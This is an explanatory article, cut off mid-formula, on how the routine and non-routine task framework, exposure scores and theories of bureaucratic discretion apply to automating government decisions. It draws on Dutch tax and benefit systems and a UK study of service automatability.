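# Which government tasks can be automated? The routine and non-routine task framework applied to public administration

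## The routine and non-routine task framework

The routine and non-routine task framework is a labour economics account of how computers change work. David Autor and Frank Levy of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Richard Murnane of Harvard University published it in 2003. They broke jobs down into tasks and sorted the tasks by whether a programmer could write down the rules for doing them. They argued that computers take over the tasks whose rules can be written down and raise the value of the human work that remains.

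Much government work seems to fit the category of routine tasks, which follow explicit rules. An official receives an application for a benefit, a licence or a visa, checks it against legal criteria and issues a decision, and colleagues repeat this process thousands of times. Governments and researchers have therefore used the framework to estimate how much administrative work machines could do. These estimates concern automatability, meaning whether a machine could technically do a task. Whether the law allows automation and whether an agency would benefit from it are separate questions, which the three economists did not consider when they defined "routine".

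### Why tasks, and not education or job titles

By the late 1990s, economists had repeatedly found that industries and firms that adopted computers also came to employ more graduates, a pattern they called "skill-biased technical change". Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, objected that this label describes the correlation without explaining it. They asked what computers do, or what people do with computers, that makes employers want educated workers.

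*The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market* (Autor and Price, 2013), which updates the 2003 article, recalls that earlier studies measured an occupation's skill demands by the average schooling of its workers. This was a poor measure because it blurred the difference between tasks and skills, which the 2003 article separated. A task is a piece of work that yields some output, whereas a skill is an ability that a worker brings to such work. A machine can replace a task, such as adding up a column of figures, and its effect on graduates depends on which tasks it replaces.

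Job titles also mislead because the work under a title changes, and counting the people who hold the title misses this. Autor and colleagues compared two editions of a US government careers handbook. In 1976 it described secretaries as typing, taking shorthand and dealing with callers. By 2000 it described them as training new staff and doing research on the internet.

### Five categories of task

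Autor and colleagues call a task routine if machines can accomplish it by "following explicit programmed rules". Their example of such a machine is the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns from instructions on punched cards. A modern computer program also follows instructions set in advance, but at vastly lower cost. A task is non-routine if people do not understand its rules well enough to write them in code.

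The framework divides both routine and non-routine tasks into those that involve handling information and those that involve handling physical things. It then divides the non-routine information tasks into analysis and dealing with people, which makes five categories.

| Category | An office example | Expected effect of computers |
|---|---|---|
| Non-routine analytic | Judging whether a firm's accounts conceal taxable income | Strong help to the worker |
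| Non-routine interactive | Calming an angry claimant and agreeing on the next step | Strong help to the worker |
| Routine cognitive | Working out the interest on a late tax payment | Substantial replacement |
| Routine manual | Sorting coded envelopes into trays | Substantial replacement |
| Non-routine manual | Cleaning the building | Little effect either way |

A task is routine in this framework if people can state the rules for doing it, even if it is difficult or interesting. Calculating latitude and longitude takes training, but it is routine. Most adults can drive through city traffic or read a scrawled cheque, but in 2003 both tasks counted as non-routine because nobody could state the rules people use to interpret what they see.

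Whether a task is routine also depends on how an organisation arranges the work. Cash machines could not verify signatures, but they took over much of the bank teller's job because banks replaced the signature with something a machine could check. Autor and colleagues credit this idea to the economist Herbert Simon, who observed in 1960 that control over the environment is a substitute for flexibility. An agency that switches from handwritten letters to an online form with fixed fields likewise makes a non-routine task routine without any advance in computing.

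### The model

The formal model has two kinds of input, routine and non-routine. Let R be routine labour, N non-routine labour, C computer capital (machines and software, in units of the work they do) and Q output. Then

Q = (R + C)^(1 − β) × N^β, with β between 0 and 1.

R and C are added together inside the bracket, so they are perfect substitutes, and an employer can buy routine work from either a clerk or a computer. The bracket is multiplied by N, so routine and non-routine work are only imperfect substitutes. Without any non-routine work, output is zero however many computers the employer buys. Because the terms multiply, more routine input also makes each hour of non-routine work more productive. The weight of non-routine work in production is β, which is small in an industry that does mostly routine processing.

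One thing drives the model from outside, the price of computer capital, ρ, which falls over time. Four consequences follow.

- The wage for a unit of routine work equals ρ, since no employer pays a clerk more than the machine costs. When ρ falls, that wage falls one for one.
- Employers use more routine input for each unit of non-routine input. The ratio (R + C)/N rises by 1/β per cent for every 1 per cent fall in ρ.
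- The wage for non-routine work rises relative to the wage for routine work, again by 1/β per cent for every 1 per cent fall in ρ.
- Workers differ in how good they are at each kind of work, and those near the margin move from routine to non-routine tasks.

If β = ½ and the price of computing halves, the routine wage halves and the non-routine wage doubles. Employers then use four times as much routine input for each unit of non-routine work. Machines supply all of the increase, because workers are leaving routine tasks. The quantity of routine work in the economy therefore grows while the number of people doing it shrinks. The exact figures depend on this convenient equation, but Autor and colleagues say their argument relies only on computers replacing people more easily in routine tasks than in non-routine ones.

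The model's account of substitution carries over to a public agency fairly easily, but its account of wages and demand carries over less safely. In the model, employers sell what they produce at a market price, and cheaper processing leads them to produce more. A benefits office does not sell its output, and the number of disabled people does not rise because calculating their awards costs less. Task models also tend to assume that displaced workers move smoothly to other work, a limitation that del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) stress in their review, *AI and jobs*. In practice, people spend time unemployed or lack the skills for the work that is growing.

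### The evidence from 1960 to 1998

To test the model, Autor and colleagues used the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* as a record of what people did at work over several decades. The US Department of Labor compiled it to help employment offices place job seekers. The department's examiners observed workplaces and rated more than 12,000 occupations on 44 scales. The economists picked one scale for each task category and attached the ratings to census and survey records of workers aged 18 to 64. They converted each rating into its rank in the 1960 distribution because the scales have no natural unit. A score of 50 is the 1960 average, and changes are measured in centiles of that distribution.

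| Category | Scale used | Change in average score, 1970 to 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-routine analytic | Mathematical reasoning | +6.8 |
| Non-routine interactive | Direction, control and planning of activities | +11.5 |
| Routine cognitive | Work to set limits, tolerances or standards | −8.7 |
| Routine manual | Finger dexterity | −4.3 |
| Non-routine manual | Eye, hand and foot coordination | −4.9 |

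Both routine scores rose during the 1960s, before computers were common in offices. They then began to fall, and most of the change from then on occurred within industries rather than through some industries growing at the expense of others.

The definition of routine is close to circular, since a routine task is one that a programmed machine can do. The claim that computers take over routine work therefore has content only if routine work is measured first and compared with what happens later. Autor and colleagues did this by calculating the routine share of 140 industries in 1960 and comparing it with computer use in 1997, which is the most telling test for anyone who wants to use routine shares as a forecast. When two industries' routine shares differed by ten percentage points in 1960, the more routine one ranked on average 19 places higher, out of 100, in computer use in 1997. That is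 a difference of about 13 percentage points in the share of staff who used a computer at work. The relationship is statistically solid, but the 1960 routine share explained only a tenth of the variation between industries, so it is a weak guide to any one industry.

Further tests linked the task shifts to computers. In the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s, industries where computer use grew faster cut their routine labour and added non-routine labour, though the link for routine manual work was weak before the 1990s. There was no significant relationship in the 1960s, as one would expect if computers were the cause. The shift also appeared among workers with the same education, most clearly among high-school graduates and people with some college. Within occupations, faster computerisation between 1977 and 1991 was linked to a larger decline in routine cognitive work, but not in routine manual work.

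In the article's best-known calculation, Autor and colleagues attributed to task shifts 60 per cent of the estimated growth in relative demand for college-educated labour between 1970 and 1998. In an earlier version, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2001) had put the share at 30 to 40 per cent. The direction of the effect is far better established than its size. The economists treat the spread of computers as an entirely external cause and describe the calculation as mainly illustrative.

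The measurements are indirect, a weakness that later uses of the framework all share in some form. Examiners did not rate whether a programmer could write down the rules of a job, so finger dexterity and work to set standards serve as proxies. The choice of proxy affects the results. When a composite of several scales replaced the single scale, the link between computers and routine cognitive work was significant only in the 1990s. The dictionary also had little coverage of service occupations.

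This evidence covers government only in part. The main sample includes public employees, and the dictionary's examples include both routine and non-routine public work. Preparing and verifying voter lists is routine cognitive work, and conducting a prosecution in court is non-routine interactive work. But when the economists tested their result against actual investment in computers, they had to leave government out because the national accounts series they used did not cover it.

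### Polanyi's paradox and learning from examples

The framework assumes that a computer can do only what someone has told it to do, step by step. This limits automation because, as the philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966, "we can know more than we can tell". A driver, for example, cannot pass on the skill of driving by explaining the theory of the motor car. Autor later named this obstacle Polanyi's paradox. People perform many tasks using tacit knowledge, which they cannot put into words and therefore cannot write into a program.

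Machine learning gets round the obstacle because nobody has to put the rule into words. In conventional software, a programmer writes the rule, such as that a claim fails if income exceeds a certain sum. In machine learning, the developer collects many past examples, each with its right answer, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs match those answers. The model then handles new cases. Teaching a machine to read handwriting, for example, requires a large stock of transcribed handwriting but no theory of how people read.

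Autor and colleagues knew about neural networks, which recognise patterns. A footnote in their 2003 article describes them as software still under development that had played little part in the computer revolution up to then. They wrote that non-routine cognitive tasks did not "(yet)" lend themselves to computers, so their definition depended on what computers could do at the time. Machines now read handwriting and drive cars through city traffic, the article's two everyday examples of non-routine work. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues conclude that the split between routine and non-routine tasks is insufficient for understanding generative AI, which produces text and images, because such systems learn implicit rules from vast quantities of data.

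Autor (2024) draws a stronger contrast in *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs*. He describes earlier computing as nearly faultless at following procedures but unable to use tacit knowledge, and the capabilities of AI as "precisely the inverse". He expects AI to combine rules with acquired experience and so support the kinds of decisions that have been reserved for doctors and lawyers. AI's weakness at procedures has since lessened, because current systems can write and run ordinary programs to do exact arithmetic.

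A need for good examples replaces the old limit. There are plenty of examples of handwriting, and readers mostly agree on what each word is. Past decisions on contested benefit claims are plentiful too, but officials disagree about which were right, and a model trained on them learns the mistakes along with the judgement. The model's rule is also implicit, spread over a great many numbers, so an official who must explain a refusal can't point to the line responsible, as they could in a conventional program.

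### From routine to exposure

Once AI could do some non-routine tasks, researchers studying which jobs it might change stopped asking whether a task was routine and began to score its exposure, meaning how far AI could do the task or speed it up. In their review, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe one team that had experts judge progress in fields such as image recognition and then linked those fields to the abilities each occupation requires. Another researcher searched AI patents for pairs of verbs and nouns, such as "diagnose" and "disease", and looked for the same pairs in job descriptions.

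The measure in widest use comes from Eloundou and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, who had people and the language model GPT-4 rate the tasks in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's successor to the old dictionary. The test is whether access to an AI system could cut the time for a task by at least half at equal quality. Raters put each task into one of four classes:

- E0: no meaningful exposure
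- E1: a general-purpose AI system suffices
- E2: the gain needs additional software built around the system
- E3: the gain depends on the ability to handle images

An E1 task scores 1, an E0 task scores 0, and E2 and E3 tasks usually score one half. Other researchers have since applied the same method to the international list of occupations.

An exposure score measures something different from a routine share. Eloundou and colleagues deliberately left open whether AI would replace workers or assist them, which is the distinction the 2003 framework was designed to draw. They also found higher exposure in better-paid occupations, whereas the routine tasks of 2003 were typically those of bookkeepers, cashiers and telephone operators. A high score also does not show that anyone uses AI for the work. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*, a November 2026 study of working conditions, notes that the score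 "is not a record of workers completing tasks with AI".

Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) rebuilt the index in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, which made it clearer how much the scores depend on the scorer. They had seven AI models rate 18,796 pairs of occupation and task, assuming a more capable system than the one of 2023, able to browse the web and work in ordinary office software. They then varied the credit a task receives when its speed-up depends on software nobody has built yet. A version of their index calibrated to real use counted fewer exposed workers than the 2023 benchmark with the customary half credit, but more with no credit. They argue that no data can settle the right credit, because it depends on how much unrealised potential one chooses to count today. Observed use is far lower than any of these scores. They found use of Anthropic's model Claude above a minimum threshold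 in only 7.6 per cent of the tasks they could match, although people may do other tasks with other products.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also object that routine shares and exposure scores both take the present list of tasks as given, although important technologies usually change that list. For example, if a benefits agency starts to receive income data directly from the tax authority, the task of checking payslips disappears, and its score gives no information about the clerk who used to do it.

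### An example: a disability benefit claim

An invented example shows how the categories and scores apply in a public office. Suppose a disability benefit claim passes through eight tasks, each taking the number of minutes shown.

| Task | Category | Why | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log the claim | Routine cognitive | Copy fixed fields into a record | 5 |
| Verify identity | Routine cognitive | Match a number and date of birth to a register | 10 |
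| Check income against a threshold | Routine cognitive | Compare two figures | 10 |
| Calculate the award | Routine cognitive | Apply a published formula | 5 |
| Scan and file papers | Routine manual | Repeat one fixed procedure | 15 |
| Interview the claimant | Non-routine interactive | Each answer shapes the next question | 60 |
| Weigh conflicting medical evidence | Non-routine analytic | No formula ranks one doctor's report above another's | 90 |
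| Decide the case and write the reasons | Non-routine analytic | The official must apply general words to one person's life | 75 |

Five of the eight tasks are routine, a share of 0.625, but they take only 45 of the 270 minutes, or about 0.17 of the working time. An agency that used the 0.625 to forecast time savings would overestimate them by a factor of nearly four.

The classification also depends on details that are not in the table. Verifying identity is routine when a clerk matches a number to a register, but if the clerk must compare a face with an old photograph, the task is non-routine under the 2003 framework, although software now does it.

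An exposure score divides the same claim differently. Scanning paper is physical and the interview takes place in person, so a rater would probably give both E0. The other six tasks need access to the agency's own records, which puts them in E2 at best under the rubric of Mouchel and colleagues. Weighted by time, the claim scores 0, 0.36 or 0.72, depending on whether E2 tasks receive no, half or full credit. The rating for a third of the total time depends on whether AI can halve the work of weighing medical evidence without loss of quality, which only trials can settle.

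The effect of automation on staff depends on which tasks it removes as well as how many. Autor and Thompson (2026) argue in the lectures *Expertise* that removing an occupation's less expert tasks raises the expertise it demands, so relative pay rises and employment falls. Removing the expert tasks has the opposite effect. For example, the number of taxi drivers grew after 2000 while their relative wages fell. In the disability office, software that took over the five routine tasks would leave fewer, more specialised caseworkers. Software that weighed the medical evidence would open the job to people without training in that task and probably lower its pay.

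## Rules and discretion: what theories of administration say about automating decisions

Scholars of public administration were classifying official decisions decades before 2003, and most of them cared more about who gets to make a decision than about whether anyone could write down the rule for it. Their central concept is discretion, the freedom that law or practice leaves an official to choose between outcomes in a case. The task framework has no category for it. An official may have discretion over whether to apply a rule that any programmer could code, and may have none in a task whose rules nobody can state.

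### Programmed and non-programmed decisions

Herbert Simon's distinction between programmed and non-programmed decisions, from a 1960 book on management, comes closest to the routine and non-routine split. Decisions are programmed to the extent that they are repetitive and "a definite procedure has been worked out for handling them", and non-programmed to the extent that they are novel, unstructured and consequential (quoted in Gorry and Morton, 1971, *A Framework for Management Information Systems*). Simon treated the two as ends of a continuous scale.

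His "program" is a procedure that an organisation follows. A passport office with a manual for replacing lost passports has programmed that decision, even if clerks do all the work by hand. "Program" describes what an organisation has already done, whereas "routine" in the 2003 sense describes what a programmer could do. A clerk who follows the manual also uses abilities that the manual doesn't explain, such as reading a signature, which no programmer in 1960 could have coded.

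Simon gave three reasons why an organisation might lack a procedure. The problem may be new, its structure may be elusive or complex, or it may be so important that it deserves "a custom-tailored treatment". Only an elusive or complex problem resembles non-routine work in the task framework. An organisation that lacks a procedure because the stakes are high has chosen not to use one. A government could publish a points formula for pardoning prisoners and have a computer apply it, but it may think pardons are too serious to decide by formula.

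Gorry and Morton, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, renamed Simon's two types "structured" and "unstructured". They also kept his division of every decision into three phases: noticing that a decision is needed, devising possible responses, and choosing one. A decision is fully structured only if someone can write rules for all three. In a simple stockroom, for example, a computer can notice that supplies have fallen below a set level, work out how much to order and place the order. If someone can write rules for only one or two of the phases, the decision is semi-structured, and Gorry and Morton expected people and computers to share it.

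The phases of a decision matter in government because an official's legal power usually concerns the choice. When software identifies the cases that need a decision, it determines which ones an official looks at, but the official's formal power to decide them stays the same.

### From street-level to system-level bureaucracy

In *Toward a Theory of Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1969), the American political scientist Michael Lipsky turned from managers to the staff who deal with the public, such as police officers, teachers and welfare caseworkers. In his later book, *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, he argued that these workers make policy in practice, because their decisions add up to what the public gets from the state. They have discretion but never enough time or money to consider every case fully, so they cope by developing routines and simplified views of their clients. Together, these can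 lead a policy away from its purpose.

Lipsky's routines differ from the routine tasks of the 2003 framework. Suppose that overworked caseworkers reject every claim with a missing payslip, although the law requires them to consider other evidence of income. The task would look repetitive and rule-based to an observer, and a programmer could quickly code the rule. But the program would automate the shortcut and leave out the step the law requires, and so would a model trained on the caseworkers' past decisions.

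In 2002 two Dutch scholars, Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, argued that computers were moving discretion away from front-line officials. In *Automated Discretion* (2020), Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens restate the argument and follow large Dutch agencies through three stages. They limit the argument to "decision factories" such as tax offices, benefit agencies and collectors of traffic fines, and make no claims about schools, courts or social work.

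- In a street-level bureaucracy, officials worked through cases one by one and often knew the applicants. Many policy areas had few detailed rules, and outsiders rarely checked decisions.
- In a screen-level bureaucracy, officials typed applications into a system and checked the decisions that came out. Early software only printed decisions neatly. Later versions supplied standard paragraphs of reasons and then applied the decision rules. Officials kept some freedom in how they read a form and entered its contents, and they could adjust the entries to get the result they wanted.
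- In a system-level bureaucracy, which took shape from the 1990s, citizens enter their own data online and the computer issues most decisions. The people who build and refine the software become the core of the organisation, although they never see an individual case.

Van Eck studied two such systems in 2015 and 2016. When a Dutch municipality registers a birth, the data pass to the Social Insurance Bank, whose software prepares an application for child benefit and lets the parents check it. In 2014 the computer decided 77 per cent of these cases. Officials handle the cases that the software marks as possible fraud, and those that involve another country and lack data. The Dutch tax authority's computers decide about 90 per cent of 11 million tax returns a year.

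The task framework treats deciding a child benefit claim as a single task, but the Dutch agencies divide the work by case. A computer decides the claims of about three families in four, and a civil servant decides the rest. Some of the civil servant's cases have rules that could be stated, but when a child is born abroad, the data may not exist in digital form, or it may cost too much to turn the law into code. Whether a case is automated therefore depends on data and cost as well as on whether anyone can write the rule.

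Designers acquire discretion because they settle questions that officials used to settle case by case. They decide which data count, which agencies' systems to connect and which loopholes in the legislation to tolerate. Legislators sometimes help by changing the law or harmonising its definitions to suit the software. This applies Simon's idea of controlling the environment to statutes, since a state can make a decision routine by rewriting the law behind it. But the codified rules may not stay legible. Both Dutch systems had grown by additions over many years, and Zouridis and colleagues report that even IT experts could no longer isolate the decision rules from the rest of the process.

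It is less certain how much discretion the front line has lost. Ministers and senior managers must still approve changes that engineers propose, so the designers have gained practical influence more than formal power. Zouridis and colleagues also cite Dutch research from 2007 which found that front-line staff had kept their room for interpretation. Computerisation had hidden this from managers and lawyers, because reports and standard instructions had replaced the personal contact through which they used to see what staff were doing. A count of automated steps would miss this discretion, because staff use it when they decide how to describe a case to the computer.

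### Rules, standards and uncertainty

In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the American legal scholar Danielle Citron used the established legal distinction between rules and standards to address which decisions an agency should automate. A rule, such as a speed limit of fifty miles per hour, fixes the outcome in advance for a given set of facts. Under a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, the outcome stays open until someone has looked at the facts. Rules let people plan, treat like cases alike and make decisions take less effort. Standards let officials fit the outcome to the person and push them to explain their choices.

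Citron argues that software inherently applies rules, so an agency that automates a policy has chosen to govern by rules. She favours automation where consistency matters more than flexibility, or where human prejudice is a greater danger than people's readiness to trust a computer. She would leave decisions to people where a policy allows someone to plead unforeseen circumstances, where a decision maker "may" act under a provision, or where a vague term requires an official to weigh conflicting aims.

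Citron fears that agencies will instead choose between rules and discretion based on cost. She recounts that IT specialists in Massachusetts talked officials out of benefits policies that would have been difficult and expensive to automate. An agency that picks its policy to suit the software can therefore remove discretion before any official has a case to decide. Programmers also change the substance of rules when they translate them into code, and the public has no opportunity to comment on the changes.

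Part of this argument, that software can apply only rules, is out of date. An official can now give a language model the file on a speeding case and get a reasoned opinion on whether the speed was reasonable. Citron's point about the word "may" still holds because it didn't depend on what software could do. A legislature that writes "may" gives someone a choice, and some statutes forbid an agency to pass that choice to a machine, however good the machine's answers are.

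Justin Bullock, an American scholar of public administration, instead sorted tasks by how complex and uncertain they are. In a 2019 article, summarised in Université Laval's *L'intelligence artificielle dans l'administration publique*, he argued that automation best suits tasks low in both, and that people should keep those high in both. Computers have largely replaced officials' discretion in processing student loans and detecting drivers who run red lights. Firefighters and police officers still use their discretion in confused situations, and technology may extend it.

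In *Artificial Discretion as a Tool of Governance* (2019), Young, Bullock and Lecy define discretion as carrying out tasks that require non-trivial decisions. In *Risk Management in the AI Era* (2020), Bullock and Young turn this approach into advice for managers and call the degree of discretion the strongest guide to how an agency should use AI.

| Discretion in the task | Front-line examples | Suggested use of AI |
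|---|---|---|
| Low | Data entry, issuing licences and permits | Full automation |
| Medium | Placing children in foster care, sentencing and parole | Forecasts and advice, with a person making the decision |
| High | Emergency response | Gathering new data and finding patterns in it |

The lowest band of this scale closely matches the routine category. Bullock and Young say that low-discretion tasks involve so little uncertainty that someone can specify them fully in advance, which is nearly the 2003 definition of a routine task. For other tasks, the scale is more useful to a manager than the single label "non-routine" because it separates work where AI might advise from work where it might only supply information.

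Bullock and Young describe discretion as making determinations that classify objects or events. This does not separate working out the correct answer from being free to choose one, a distinction the next comparison needs. By their description, a clerk who works out whether a pen stroke is a 1 or a 7 is exercising discretion, although the clerk is not free to prefer one digit to the other. Bullock and Young's reasons for keeping people in charge also go beyond uncertainty. They expect the public to resist giving machines the final say, and they argue that people need "the recognizable accountability of a human face" after a disaster. That argument would hold even if the machine made better decisions.

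A single scale may not capture how AI affects discretion. Bullock, Young and Wang (2020) compared the use of AI in health insurance auditing and in policing. They concluded that its effect on discretion does not rise or fall steadily as an organisation moves from street-level to system-level work.

### Stating the rule and having a choice

Whether anyone can state the rule and whether the official has a choice are separate questions, and together they give four kinds of task.

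| | The official has no choice of outcome | The official has a choice of outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Someone can state the rule | Working out a child benefit rate from the child's age | Charging a late-filing penalty that the official may reduce |
| Nobody can state the rule | Reading a date of birth on a handwritten form | Deciding whether to place a child in foster care |

The task framework and the theories of discretion agree that a computer can and may work out the child benefit rate, and that a person should make the foster care decision. In the earlier example of the disability claim, calculating the award is like the first task and deciding the case is like the second. Routine tasks are not always the automatable ones, however. A computer can read the handwritten form even though reading it is a non-routine task, while the late-filing penalty is routine but should not be automated.

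Reading handwriting counted as non-routine in 2003, but it involves no discretion. A handwritten date of birth has only one correct reading, so an official who misreads it is simply making a mistake, and a machine that reads it takes no choice away from anyone. Once machine learning could do the reading, an agency had only to ask how often the machine made errors and how easily people could correct them.

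Suppose a tax office charges £10 for each day a return is late, and the law lets officials reduce the charge for a good reason. Software can easily compute the £120 charge for a return that is twelve days late, but if the taxpayer spent those twelve days in hospital, an official must still decide whether to reduce it.

Deciding a penalty for a missed tax deadline involves a routine calculation and a non-routine judgement about excuses. Listing these as separate tasks helps to classify them correctly, until the agency writes its own rule about excuses. Suppose it cancels the penalty for any stay in hospital and accepts no other excuse. Every step now follows a stated rule, so the whole process would count as routine under the framework. But the law still allows officials to accept other excuses, so a taxpayer who missed the deadline while caring for a dying parent has lost a chance that the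 legislature meant people to have.

Whether someone can state the rule indicates whether an agency can write an ordinary program or needs machine learning. Whether the official has a choice indicates whether the agency needs a person to decide. Only a change in the law, not better AI, can remove the official's choice about the penalty. An estimate based on routine shares will count the penalty as automatable and may leave out the handwriting, and these errors may not cancel out.

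### Do the facts ever fit the rule?

The table is based on the assumption that some tasks leave an official no choice. Critics of automation can object that no such tasks exist, because rules are written in general terms and someone must match the particular facts of each case to those terms. Citron acknowledges in a footnote that police officers use their own judgement about whether a driver has broken even the speed limit, her model of a rule. If officers always ignore drivers who are slightly over the limit, the limit they enforce is higher than the one on the sign.

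Benefits law has many such cases. A formula may set an award according to household income, and the arithmetic is simple. But somebody must first decide whether, for example, two friends who share a flat, a car and a bank account are one household.

*Street–Level Algorithms* (Alkhatib and Bernstein, 2019) explains why this might be a lasting difference between officials and machines. An official can notice that a case is unfamiliar, think about what the policy is for, and adjust their understanding of it before deciding. A trained classifier already has a fixed boundary between its categories. It places the new case on one side or the other, sometimes with high confidence, and its developers can move the boundary only after somebody has reported the error.

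One example comes from Facebook, which had to decide how its ban on nudity applied to photographs of breastfeeding. After mothers protested in 2008, the company allowed such pictures, and its moderators then met cases nobody had foreseen. They had to decide whether a picture counted as breastfeeding if the baby was not feeding, or if the person at the breast was an older child or an adult. The moderators debated the purpose of the policy and refined it as they went, whereas the software used later applied whatever boundary its training had produced.

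The objection is right that judgement could matter in any case, but that doesn't mean it matters in most. Dutch computers decide millions of tax returns because most taxpayers' facts have already reached the state in a standard form, such as a salary reported by an employer. Somebody exercised judgement earlier, when designing the categories of the payroll data, and an official who reopened the question for each employee would usually reach the same answer. The number of returns decided by computer is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because it doesn't measure how many decisions were right. Still, an objection that applied equally to every case would rule out all law by general rules, including rules that people rely on to know their rights and obligations.

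The harder problem is finding the minority of cases in which judgement would change the result. In the Dutch systems, software selects cases for officials mainly because they show a risk of fraud or lack data. Neither criterion identifies a claimant whose data are complete but whose situation the rule's drafters did not anticipate. The agencies rely on citizens to spot errors, which can be difficult to correct. Zouridis and colleagues found that when an official retracted a decision already stored as a code, the system could not delete it, only attach a note that it was wrong. The case for automating easy decisions therefore depends on a separate way of recognising hard ones, which has to look for hardship as well as fraud.

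Newer AI has narrowed the gap that Alkhatib and Bernstein describe. Given the text of a policy and an account of an odd case, a language model can compare the case with the policy's purpose and flag it for an official before anyone issues a decision. But when moderators or officials settle a new kind of case, their reasoning can still guide colleagues who meet the next one, while a model's reasoning about one claim has no effect on the next unless the agency has built a way to store it. Somebody must then decide whether that reasoning should become policy.

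### The cost of keeping discretion

Defenders of automation reply that discretion also lets officials treat similar people differently. Bell (2021), in *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?*, lists inconsistent decisions by low-level officials among the long-standing problems of government that AI could in theory reduce, though he warns that its opacity threatens basic values of administrative law. Coglianese and Lai, in *Assessing Automated Administration*, make the broader point that officials make errors simply because they are human, and that some of those errors have led to tragedies. A fair comparison would measure the machine against the overworked official Lipsky described, who has a few minutes for each file, rather than an ideal one.

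Discretion can produce bias even when the official is not prejudiced. Alkhatib and Bernstein point out that women are less likely to ask for exceptions, so a teacher who grants every request to waive a course requirement may waive it more often for men. Lipsky doubted that the social backgrounds of front-line workers could explain bias, and tried to explain why biased attitudes develop and persist in this kind of work. If he was right, an agency that hires fairer people but leaves them with the same caseload will see less improvement than it hopes.

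Automation removes differences between officials, but it removes a bias only if the designers leave that bias out of the code. Zouridis and colleagues say that the prejudices of individual officials no longer play a role in allocating public benefits in system-level bureaucracies. Their own example of the old system complicates this claim. Dutch officials once gave women students smaller grants than men, assuming that women could sew their own clothes. Officials shared this informal rule, which was simple enough to program, and a computer would have applied it to every woman.

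Uniformity can do harm. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh (2023), in *AI and bureaucratic discretion*, argues that AI systems in government often act like indifferent bureaucrats and make an agency's moral outlook too homogeneous. In an office of fifty caseworkers, where some are strict and others lenient, one person's mistaken attitude affects only that person's cases, whereas a single system that is too strict or too lenient affects every claimant.

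Citron suggests using software to discipline discretion while leaving it with the official. The program would list the factors that the law makes relevant and require the official to record a reason and the weight given to each. Managers and courts could then compare how officials treat similar people. The value of these records depends largely on whether officials have time to complete them properly. The screen-level systems in the Netherlands already offered ready-made paragraphs of reasons, which a hurried official could accept without thinking about the case.

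## Sorting government services into tasks: the UK study

To estimate how much of its decision work is routine, a government needs a list of the decisions it makes. The UK government had no official public list in 2023, so researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, the country's national institute for data science and AI, applied the task framework to the services on an unofficial one (Straub, Hashem and colleagues, 2024, *AI for bureaucratic productivity*). In a decision-based service, an official body must decide something about the applicant, such as whether to issue a passport. The researchers estimated that 84 per cent of the transactions in these services are highly automatable, where a transaction is one exchange with a public body that leaves a record.

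Straub and colleagues treated each government service as a bundle of tasks, whereas labour economists had mostly treated occupations that way. This let them ask how much of the work in a service such as licensing could be done by machine, without assuming that anyone's whole job would disappear. They knew of no earlier study that had applied the framework to government in detail.

### Counting services and transactions

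The list came from a website maintained by civil servants who work on digital services. The Government Digital Service, the unit that oversees online public services, had recommended the site. The list held 377 active services run by 57 central government organisations, with names such as "Get a passport urgently" and "Apply for a basic criminal record check". The team classed 201 of them as decision-based by hand. Some of the other 176 only gave information, and the team counted those as already automated. The rest had too little public data to classify or required a special government account.

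Transaction volumes were harder to find. Until 2017 the government published counts for many services on its Performance Platform website. The team matched services to those counts and then to older records from the Government Digital Service, and finally searched the web, which gave them volumes for 118 services. For the other 259, they built a regression model that predicted volume from the type of service and the number of visits to its web page. The model accounted for 81 per cent of the variation in volumes.

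Together, the 377 services handle an estimated 965 million transactions a year, of which 866 million come from counts and 99 million from the model. More than 600 million belong to a single service, "Check if a vehicle is taxed", partly because number-plate cameras and insurers query it automatically. The median service handles about 44,000. The 201 decision-based services account for 143 million transactions, or 15 per cent of the total.

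Straub and colleagues point out that errors in the model barely affect the overall total of 965 million transactions, but they may matter more for the 143 million decision-based ones. Most of the counted transactions are vehicle tax checks, which are not decision-based, so the 99 million predicted transactions could in principle make up more than two-thirds of the decision-based total. Straub and colleagues do not divide that total into counted and predicted transactions, but they released data giving the source of each volume, so others could work out the split.

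Matching services to counts was difficult. Many services were only a few years old, created because of the pandemic and the UK's departure from the European Union. The government had restructured others, including the main welfare benefits. Straub and colleagues concluded that an agency should automate general procedures, such as checking that information is accurate, because a tool built for one service may outlast that service.

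The count also leaves out most of what the state does. It covers only central government and only the transactions that start a service. For example, it includes about 444,000 new claims a year for Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, but none of the work on almost 1.4 million existing claims. Straub and colleagues believe that a full count across the public sector would reach tens of billions of transactions. Nobody knows whether the missing transactions are more or less routine than those in the sample, so the 84 per cent figure may not apply to them.

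### From a web page to a score

The researchers used 193 task statements from the International Standard Classification of Occupations, the International Labour Organization's catalogue of what people in each occupation do. For each service, at least one researcher read the web page and guidance, followed the steps an applicant would take, and inferred from those steps which statements described what officials would have to do to complete the transaction.

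Services received 7.1 tasks on average. The paper gives the maximum as 230, which must be a misprint, because a single service with 230 tasks would push the standard deviation above 15, and the reported figure is 3.5. Four task statements each applied to more than 100 services. One concerned verifying the accuracy of information, and the other three concerned recording, filing or storing it.

The team then sorted the tasks into the framework's five categories, drawing on *Measuring the Routine and Non-Routine Task Content* by the Amsterdam economists Mihaylov and Tijdens (2019). They had read all 3,264 occupational tasks in the international classification and assigned each to one or more categories.

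The score for a service, which Straub and colleagues call the Automatability of Service Tasks index, starts from the difference between its routine and non-routine tasks. If R is the number of routine tasks and N the number of non-routine tasks, the first step is

(R − N) / (R + N),

which runs from −1, when every task is non-routine, to 1, when every task is routine. Adding 1 and dividing by 2 rescales it to run from 0 to 1:

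½ × [(R − N) / (R + N) + 1] = R / (R + N).

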